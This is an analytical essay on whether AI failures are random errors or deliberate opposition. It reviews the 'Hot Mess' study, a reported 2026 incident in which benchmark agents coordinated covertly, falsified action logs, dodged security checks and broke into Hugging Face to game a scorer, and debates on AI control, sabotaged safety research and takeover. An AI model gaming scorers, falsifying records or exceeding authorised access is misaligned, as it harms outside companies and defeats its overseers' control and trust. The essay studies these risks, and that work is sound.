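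The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. These were leading models in the summer of 2025, but developers have since released much stronger ones. The models answered difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions and questions about their own attitude to safety, and fixed bugs in real software. The researchers collected at least 30 answers per question. For the science and general-knowledge questions, they placed ten different sets of example questions before each question and collected three answers with each set.

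Thirty samples were enough for stable averages over a whole set of questions, but not for individual questions, and they are far too few to detect rare behaviour. By the 3/n rule, 30 runs without a given kind of failure rule out only rates above 10%.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent mistakes

Hägele and colleagues grouped questions by the average length of the reasoning that models wrote before answering, and error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. In the coding tasks, error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions a model took. On those tasks, o3-mini had the lowest error-incoherence when tasks were short but the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. Among the Qwen3 models, error-incoherence and the rate at which it rose were nearly the same at every size, even though the larger models answered more questions correctly.

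To control for question difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split each question's samples at the median reasoning length, or at the median number of actions for coding tasks. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Both halves contain the same questions, so the difference can't be explained by models reasoning longer about harder questions and making more haphazard mistakes on them.

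The comparison has another possible explanation. A short argument may make only one wrong answer look plausible, while a long one can do so for several. Short answers would then share the same mistake and long answers would vary because of how the question is built, not because the model loses track of its reasoning. Another experiment in the study suggests that longer reasoning is not harmful in itself. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is struggling with a question, rather than the cause of its inconsistency.

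The results for model size are more mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, larger models made less consistent mistakes, but Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. The Gemma3 family showed a similar pattern on the general-knowledge questions, while Llama3 did not show the drop in consistency on the hardest ones.

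They also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Each network had to predict the optimizer's next step. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right target before they learned to follow a long path to it reliably.

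Averaging several answers reduces variance but does not reduce bias. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E. If half of a model's error were variance, averaging 32 answers would remove about 48% of the total error. This works for exam questions but not for most actions. A company could ask its storage agent 32 times which files are obsolete and take the most common answer, but it can't average deletions after the agent has carried out the first.

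### Does inconsistency make a system safer?

Hägele and colleagues see their results as some evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like AIs pursuing goals they weren't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the blogger RobertM objects that the paper's measure of incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent, because more than 99.9% of its error is variance. Yet it would make hardly any errors, so it could pursue a goal against people's interests extremely well. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count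 as perfectly coherent by the same measure.

RobertM also thinks the abstract stresses the few results in which larger models were less consistent, although consistency stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. He points out that the small networks trained to imitate an optimizer missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it. Their bias doesn't show that they were pursuing a different target, so we can learn little from it about misaligned goals.

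The research team accepted some of this criticism in a reply. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligent systems.

Even under a better name, the measure could not separate random failures from deliberate ones. A consistent mistake counts as bias whether or not the system has a harmful goal. If the storage agent always misreads dates written in the American order, it will delete the wrong files every time, and its error is all bias. The hostile storage agent, by contrast, deletes the backups only when the engineer is away, so if the engineer's absence varies from run to run, its behaviour looks like variance. If the agent recognises the runs as tests, it shows no error. One commenter on RobertM's post added that the best strategy in many games is to choose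 moves at random in the right proportions, so a perfect player would look inconsistent.

Error-incoherence also doesn't measure how bad a failure is. Suppose two storage agents each fail once in 30 runs. One leaves a temporary file undeleted, and the other wipes all three copies of the company's data. If each run counts only as a pass or a fail, both agents have an error-incoherence of 97%. Hägele and colleagues cite a July 2025 news report about an AI coding tool that wiped out a software company's database. They list it among failures that seem random and serve no coherent goal, which shows that such failures can be serious.

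Another commenter gave the best defence of the study. He argued that a very capable system with the wrong goal should usually identify and take the action that best serves that goal. Its failures would then be consistent, so finding mostly inconsistent failures is some evidence against such a system. He called this evidence extremely weak, but liked having a way to study the question. His assessment seems fair. The study is good evidence about the everyday errors of 2025 models on tasks with known answers, but much weaker evidence about rare failures or models that hide their aims.

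Hägele and colleagues name another limit that later proved important. They believe the score in their tasks rewarded what people really wanted. Where a score does not, they worry that bias from the badly specified objective would become the main source of error, because the other sources shrink as models improve.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

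OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that requires an agent to break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code called a flag. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. The benchmark's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve through the intended flaw.

Many agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some noticed that other agents were using the same internal infrastructure, and one started leaving messages there. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

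Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They could have had full marks by handing in those flags, because OpenAI used no automated scorer to check the records of their work and reject flags obtained in the wrong way. But the agents had read the paper that describes the benchmark and expected such a scorer, so they spent days trying to find out how the scoring worked and how to falsify their records.

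This search led to the break-in. The agents were looking for data stored at Hugging Face that might show how the scorer was built. Early on July 11, one of them found a way into the company's systems and shared it. More than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in, and about 700 took part over the whole period.

The message board made the search far more effective. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one in a thousand chance of finding a way in, there would be a 70% chance that at least one succeeded. Only one or two isolated agents would normally get in, but with a shared board, one agent's success lets in all the others. The board therefore became a common cause of failure across hundreds of agents.

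### Scatter, proxy or opposition?

The agents' motives suggest that they were pursuing a proxy. OpenAI wanted to measure how well its models could attack software, but the agents were trying to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have more than one motive.

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
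|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Seeing what turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to understand the scorer. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but other evidence supports them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had already said the models acted without malicious intent. It also quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

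Ward and colleagues' test for intention gives the same result. If the agents had been certain to get the information about the scorer anyway, they would not have needed to break into Hugging Face. They therefore intended to get the information and to break in as a means of getting it. Nothing suggests that they intended to hurt the company.

The agents were working for OpenAI, and they often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Agents often planned how to get past automated security checks at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and at least 96 records contain false entries that agents made on purpose. All the false entries investigators found were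 small, obvious tests. The agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, and they very rarely discussed hiding from people.

The break-in was therefore a deliberate failure, because the agents competently pursued a passing score in a way OpenAI would not have wanted. They worked against OpenAI's controls only to get that score, so they resemble the cost-cutting storage agent that disables an alarm rather than the hostile agent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) likewise describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks.

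The agents' behaviour also varied a lot. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% took part in the message board, and chance probably helped decide which ones. Those that did were often clumsy. One proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and then went ahead. Another accidentally impersonated another agent and set off something unwanted. Several raised false alarms and apologised. In a study of single agents, these mistakes would look like variance, but they did not stop the group from getting into Hugging Face. A group that shares what it learns can make up for a lot of individual inconsistency if it needs to succeed only once.

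Many agents also helped others with no benefit to their own task, and some ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so they were not simply seeking high scores. Mallen expected selfish fitness-seekers to report each other for a reward, but only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that developers had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of this behavior, but the investigation did not cover that question.

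A few agents limited their actions for ethical reasons. One refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Another kept using its stolen access but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because of the "huge ethical risks". A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulation of a real person. A pure maximizer would not have had these limits, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what agents did.

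### How much harm followed?

The agents got into several private databases and code repositories at Hugging Face and shared what they found on the message board. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they entered other outside companies' systems as well. The intrusion was serious but far from catastrophic, and none of these accounts mentions agents destroying Hugging Face's data.

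The limited harm is not strong evidence that the agents were harmless. Around 01:30 on July 12, many of them stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an unexpected outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face did not lock out the rest until July 13. Nobody knows what the coordinators would have done with more time, and the investigators did not examine whether the agents would have caused worse harm under other conditions.

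The conditions were also unusual. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available but ran without its usual filters against cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the company's safeguards for released products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The outside investigators did not check that claim.

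The investigators' own evidence also has weaknesses. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published version, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the *Brief independent investigation* called these terms extremely restrictive and argued for the kind of access accident investigators have. There was also so much material that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of it. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it misled them on purpose.

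Still, the main conclusion about motive looks sound. The agents wrote quite openly about cheating, and although they wanted to falsify the records of their actions, they seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning. If they had a hidden plan to harm Hugging Face or OpenAI, the roughly 1,300 records show very little sign of it.

The known cases from 2025 and 2026 can be sorted as follows.

| Failure | Most likely kind | Evidence | Known harm |
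|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 contradicts itself on a question about being disconnected | Scatter | The answer changed in almost every sample | None |
| A coding tool wipes a company's database (July 2025) | Scatter, but uncertain | It served no apparent goal | The company's database |
| Agents overload an internal system at OpenAI (July 4, 2026) | By-product | An outage followed from the volume of their activity | A temporary outage |
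| Agents falsify records of their actions (July 2026) | Opposition as a means to a proxy | They wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer | Small false entries |
| Agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Proxy, with opposition as a means | 97 of 100 wanted information about the scorer | Access to private data and systems |

No AI system in these five cases clearly opposed its principals as an end in itself. But a system that did so competently would try to avoid detection, so it might not appear in the table. Five cases that people happened to notice also can't show how common each kind of failure is.

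### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several early warnings of the kind that Rohin Shah hoped for. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. In late June, agents gained administrator access to an internal system, and on July 4 their heavy use of it caused the outage. OpenAI fixed the weakness and replaced the system on July 6, which erased the old messages. It approved new experiments the next day, and by July 8 new agents were communicating again.

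After OpenAI blocked one way to cheat, new agents soon found another, because they still had impossible tasks and still looked for ways to cheat. If the problem had been a random fault in the old system, the repair would probably have ended it.

To prevent a repeat, developers need to know where the tendency came from. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026) describes METR's proposal that outside researchers investigate whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned remedies would address the cause. If training had rewarded agents for cheating on impossible tasks, better scoring might remove much of the problem, but fixing one benchmark would not remove a more general habit of treating controls as obstacles.

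One of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and adds that it might be the last. More capable agents might do the same thing with fewer blunders, which would leave their developers fewer signs to notice.

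## When could random errors be the greater danger?

Random errors could do more expected harm than deliberate failures because they are much more common, even if each deliberate failure does far more harm. AI systems make ordinary mistakes every day, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face was a single incident.

In a simple model for comparing the two, a developer rents the storage agent to 1,000 companies, and each copy takes 100,000 actions a year. A catastrophe is the permanent loss of everything the companies store. All the model's numbers are illustrative.

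random risk ≈ actions per year × error rate × catastrophic share of errors

If one action in 1,000 is an error, the copies make 100,000 errors a year between them. If one error in 100 million is catastrophic, the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year. The base rate, ε, is the error rate times the share of errors that are catastrophic, which here is 10^-11 per action.

deliberate risk = chance that the deployed system is opposed to its principals × chance that it succeeds

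If the deployed system has a 1% chance each year of being opposed to its principals, and such a system has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe, this risk is also 0.1% a year. Changing any one of these numbers alone makes the two risks unequal.

| Change to the break-even case | Random risk per year | Deliberate risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Ten times as many actions | 1% | 0.1% |
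| One action in 10,000 is an error | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| One error in a million is catastrophic | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| One error in 10 billion is catastrophic | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 10% chance of opposition | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.01% chance of opposition | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 90% chance of success | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Renting out more copies of a model raises the risk from random errors in proportion, because each copy makes its own errors. It doesn't raise the chance of deliberate opposition in the same way, because all the copies share the same aims. More copies might still give a model with opposed aims more opportunities to do harm.

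In the model, both catastrophes are equally harmful. If the deliberate one did ten times as much harm, a 0.1% chance of opposition would make the expected harms equal.

The developer can count actions and errors, but the share of errors that are catastrophic is much harder to estimate. After a year with 100,000 errors and no catastrophe, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000. That is 3,000 times the share in the model, and it would make a catastrophe 95% likely every year. If the developer thinks that shares of one in a million, one in 100 million and one in 10 billion are equally plausible, the average risk is about 3.2% a year, almost all of it from the one-in-a-million figure. The chance of opposition is at least as uncertain, so either deliberate failures or random errors could easily be the greater danger.

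### Accidents in tightly coupled systems

How often an error becomes a catastrophe depends heavily on the system around it. The sociologist Charles Perrow studied this after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarises Perrow's argument in his book *Normal Accidents* that catastrophic accidents are unavoidable in any sufficiently complex system with enough feedback loops.

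Perrow was most worried about systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* describes a tightly coupled process as one that has to finish within a certain time once it has started. Operators then have little time to work out what is going wrong.

Complexity matters so much because the number of pairs of parts that can fail together grows much faster than the number of parts. Suppose a system has 1,000 parts, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a minor fault on any day. The parts form about 500,000 pairs, and an average of one pair every two days has both parts faulty. If one pair in 10,000 causes a disaster when both parts fail together, the system has a disaster about once in 55 years. With 10,000 equally reliable parts, there are a hundred times as many pairs and a disaster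 about every 200 days. Testing each part separately would never reveal the dangerous pairs. Safety devices can add to the problem because they increase the number of parts.

An accident may not require a faulty part. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes failure as one of the behaviours a system's design allows. The designers would probably have changed the design if they had foreseen the failure.

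*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2018 argument by Maas that AI systems are prone to accidents of this kind because they are complex and opaque, they interact quickly, and their designers compete with each other and have objectives besides safety. Remedies that follow from this argument include making AI systems easier to interpret, keeping them out of some important functions, and limiting their autonomy or speed.

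Under Perrow's theory, not every disaster is inevitable. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that he blamed serious management failures for the chemical leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Chernobyl accident. Other researchers, partly in reaction to him, studied how organisations that run dangerous technology avoid accidents. Dietterich concludes that in high-risk uses, people and AI systems together must work as well as these organisations do. If that is possible, the share of errors that cause catastrophes depends on how well people manage a system as well as on its design.

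### False warnings of a nuclear attack

On June 3, 1980, at about 2:26 a.m., a display at the US Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated the false alert in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980).

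The warnings came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that analysed data from satellites and radars. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The test messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

All the command posts concluded within minutes that the warnings were false. The satellites and radars had detected no missiles, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts saw different numbers. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat. Three days later, NORAD reproduced the fault while trying to find it, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

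Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to unleashing nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and many more steps stood between starting engines and an attack. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, Congress's auditing agency, concluded that recent false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis". The two judgements are compatible, since a crisis can be serious without bringing a country close to war.

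The warning system had several stages of checking. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual data and 147 about detections that might be a threat. Four incidents led to a conference with more senior officers, and none led to the final kind, which would have included the president. These figures are reassuring about the early stages but less informative about the last one. Four cases handled correctly by senior officers would, on their own, rule out only a failure rate above about 53%.

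The June errors were random, which is why the officers could recognise them. An opponent trying to fake an attack would have sent every command post the same plausible sequence of launches, and might have tried to deceive the satellites and radars too. Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the officers could have responded well if stray data had come just before a real attack.

An earlier accident produced a more convincing false alarm. On November 9, 1979, test data accidentally entered the live warning system and made it show a mass attack, according to GAO. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger", according to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records. Random faults would almost never have produced such an orderly picture of an attack, but people had already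 designed one for an exercise, and a single mistake put it on the screens.

Random errors can cause a complex catastrophe much more often than its complexity suggests, because an existing shortcut can reduce many steps to one. If an engineer has written a script that deletes every copy of a customer's data when the customer closes an account, a storage agent can destroy all of a customer's data by running the script on the wrong customer. NORAD removed this kind of shortcut by building a separate test facility for $16 million and changing the line checks so that they no longer looked like attack warnings.

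The false alerts are evidence that an accident can come within a few steps of catastrophe even with no opponent involved, and that independent sensors and time to think are valuable. If an AI system had been set to launch the bombers as soon as the numbers changed, the same broken chip would have been far more dangerous.

### Safety research that only looks sound

Random errors might also cause a catastrophe indirectly, through mistakes in AI safety research. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *The Case Against AI Control Research* that such mistakes are a more likely cause of disaster than an early AI system secretly working against its developers. "AI control" means safeguards designed to work even if an AI system is trying to get around them.

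Wentworth imagines a company with an AI system about as capable as a human researcher. The company asks it how to make a far more capable system safe, and its answer looks right but is wrong. Nobody can test the answer properly without building the more capable system, which may be too dangerous to correct. The company believes it has solved the problem and builds that system. Checking the first system for hidden aims wouldn't help, because it might have none.

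He compares such answers to AI-generated pictures of baby peacocks with tiny fanned-out tails. Real peacock chicks look nothing like this, but someone who has never seen one can't tell from the pictures. They would need to see a real chick, and a company planning the first superintelligent system has no such system to examine yet.

A two-stage calculation shows why this argument could matter. Suppose early AI systems that oppose their developers have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they don't cause one, there is a 50% chance that developers later rely on a safety plan that fails. The chance of avoiding both disasters is then 45%. Halving the first risk would raise it to 47.5%, while halving the second would raise it to 67.5%. These numbers are also illustrative, and halving the second risk helps more only if that risk is the larger one.

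Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI control, did not think the argument justified putting less than about 20% of safety research into control. He thinks stopping early systems from escaping or sabotaging research would clearly reduce the risk, whatever happens later. Wentworth replied about eight months later that they had identified their disagreement but not settled it. Wentworth expects such deliberate sabotage to be unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

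Alex Mallen's Redwood Research essay on fitness-seekers describes a similar danger, which he calls "Potemkin work" after the showy villages that hid poor conditions. A fitness-seeker tries to do well only in ways that somebody might check. Developers can check many capability improvements by running an experiment, but a plan for keeping future systems safe is much harder to check. AI systems could therefore speed up the development of more powerful AI while doing little to make it safe.

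In *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski calls Wentworth's scenario plausible. One reader objected that an AI system with bad ideas about safety is simply a weak system, so its ideas for building more powerful AI should be just as bad. Demski answered that developers can quickly test whether an idea improves a system now, but not what it will lead to later, so they would discard ideas that fail at once and keep those whose problems take months or years to appear.

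His example was a developer who tried a tool that builds whole applications from a short description. The tool seemed like magic until, after a few hours, the developer decided that it mainly worked well on the simple examples people try first. Demski's reply explains how a system could be useful for improving AI and still give bad advice about safety, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

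#### Is this a random error?

Low-quality research isn't purely random if training selects for work that looks good. In the discussion of *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Wentworth points out that people who judge hard-to-check work make predictable mistakes. An answer that exploits those mistakes can score higher than a correct one, and training will reinforce it.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 research proposals, of which five are sound. Reviewers accept all the sound ones and catch 90% of the flawed ones, so they also accept nine or ten flawed proposals. About one accepted proposal in three is sound. If training teaches the system what persuades the reviewers, they may catch only half of the flawed proposals, even though the system is no worse at research. They would then accept about 48 flawed proposals, and only about one accepted proposal in ten would be sound.

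Such a system pursues a proxy, the reviewers' approval, and does not aim to cause a disaster. Mallen also allows for more ordinary explanations: the system may have had too little feedback to learn the work, or it may not try very hard. Better scoring should quickly improve a fitness-seeker's work, since it tries to do well on whatever developers measure, but would help less if the system lacked the skill. Mallen adds that poor AI research could even be useful if it slows AI development and gives people more time to do the safety work themselves.

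The catastrophe at the end of Wentworth's story may still be a deliberate failure. The early system's mistake causes harm by letting developers build a more capable system whose aims they have failed to control. In the simple model, poor safety research makes opposition more likely in later systems. Counting the resulting catastrophe twice, as an error and as a deliberate failure, would overstate the total risk.

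### What holds back a system with its own aims?

The risk from deliberate failures could be small even if some systems oppose their principals, because such a system may not want to cause a catastrophe, may not dare to, or may be unable to. The model's 10% chance of success could be the product of four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier events having occurred.

| Condition for a system opposed to its principals | Illustrative chance |
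|---|---|
| A catastrophe would serve its aim | 50% |
| It tries despite the risk of getting caught | 50% |
| It has enough access | 80% |
| It has enough skill | 50% |
| All four | 10% |

A system with its own aims is not trying to do as much harm as possible. If the storage agent secretly wanted computing power for its own project, it might take over idle machines and hide the electricity bill. The company would object, but the agent would gain nothing by destroying the backups. It might protect them, since a total loss would lead to an investigation. The earlier calculations describe the worst case because they assumed a hostile optimizer that ranks catastrophic states highest.

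The risk of getting caught can also deter an agent from attacking, as with the agent that considered seizing the rating system. If an agent already gets 90% of what it wants and would lose everything if an attack failed, it gains by attacking only if its chance of success is above 90%.

Developers could use this to make deals with an AI system. Mallen suggests giving fitness-seekers most of what they want as long as they appear to cooperate. He also suggests tests that reward a system for revealing its unwanted motives, so that developers can stop using that system. But if developers remove every system that confesses, they may be left with those that distrust the offer or want to stay in use.

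Because fitness-seekers are selfish, developers can also use one copy to monitor another. The monitor might still let an attack through if it expected the people checking its work to miss the attack too. Developers can also divide a large project into small tasks so that each copy has less opportunity to benefit from a takeover, but the copies will then cooperate less well.

Fear of getting caught can lead to more harm instead of preventing it. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how to get their cheating past an automated scorer.

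### Does greater capability make deliberate failures the larger danger?

Greater capability weakens some of these limits much more than others. A more skilful system is more likely to succeed and better at avoiding detection. Deals work less well once the system can get what it wants more reliably by taking it than by relying on people's promises. Mallen expects control methods to become unreliable at the levels of capability where fitness-seekers are most likely to attempt a takeover. Access depends more on what people allow, though a skilful system may find ways around its permissions. Greater capability alone doesn't give a system a reason to cause a catastrophe, unless it makes taking control a useful way to protect what the system already has.

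Meanwhile, more capable systems usually make fewer mistakes on a given task. *The Hot Mess of AI* found that the remaining mistakes don't always become more consistent, but a system whose mistakes are inconsistent can still fail rarely. These two trends suggest that deliberate failures will become the larger danger as AI improves.

This argument is plausible, but it assumes that people keep using AI in the same way. In a hypothetical series of three generations of a system, each has a tenth of the error rate of the one before. Every generation has a 1% chance of being opposed to its principals. An attack by an opposed system would succeed 10% of the time in the first generation, 50% in the second and 95% in the third. An opposed system would get 90% of what it wants by cooperating, so it would attack only in the third generation.

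| Generation | Random risk, same use | Random risk, ten times the use each time | Random risk, ten times the use and ten times the catastrophic share each time | Deliberate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.1% | 9.5% | 0.95% |

If people use the third generation as they used the first, deliberate failure is almost a thousand times as likely to cause a catastrophe as random error. If use grows tenfold with each generation, better reliability only keeps the risk from random errors constant. If people also trust the systems with more dangerous work, so that a larger share of errors is catastrophic, random errors remain the larger danger throughout.

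Error rates may not fall quickly as systems become more capable, because people give more capable systems harder tasks, including research that nobody can check well. A system can improve at every old task and still make as many mistakes on its new tasks as it used to make on the old ones.

In the last column, deterrence keeps the deliberate risk at zero for two generations, and then the risk jumps to almost 1%. Good behaviour in the first two generations would give little warning of the jump. Real systems would misjudge their chances, so some might attack too early and fail, which would alert their developers. Overcautious systems might wait longer than they needed to.

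When an AI is reliable, people may also be tempted to remove safeguards that protect against both kinds of failure. If the storage agent makes so few mistakes that the company lets it manage the disconnected copy in the vault, one wrong command could destroy all the data, and a hostile agent would already have access to that copy.
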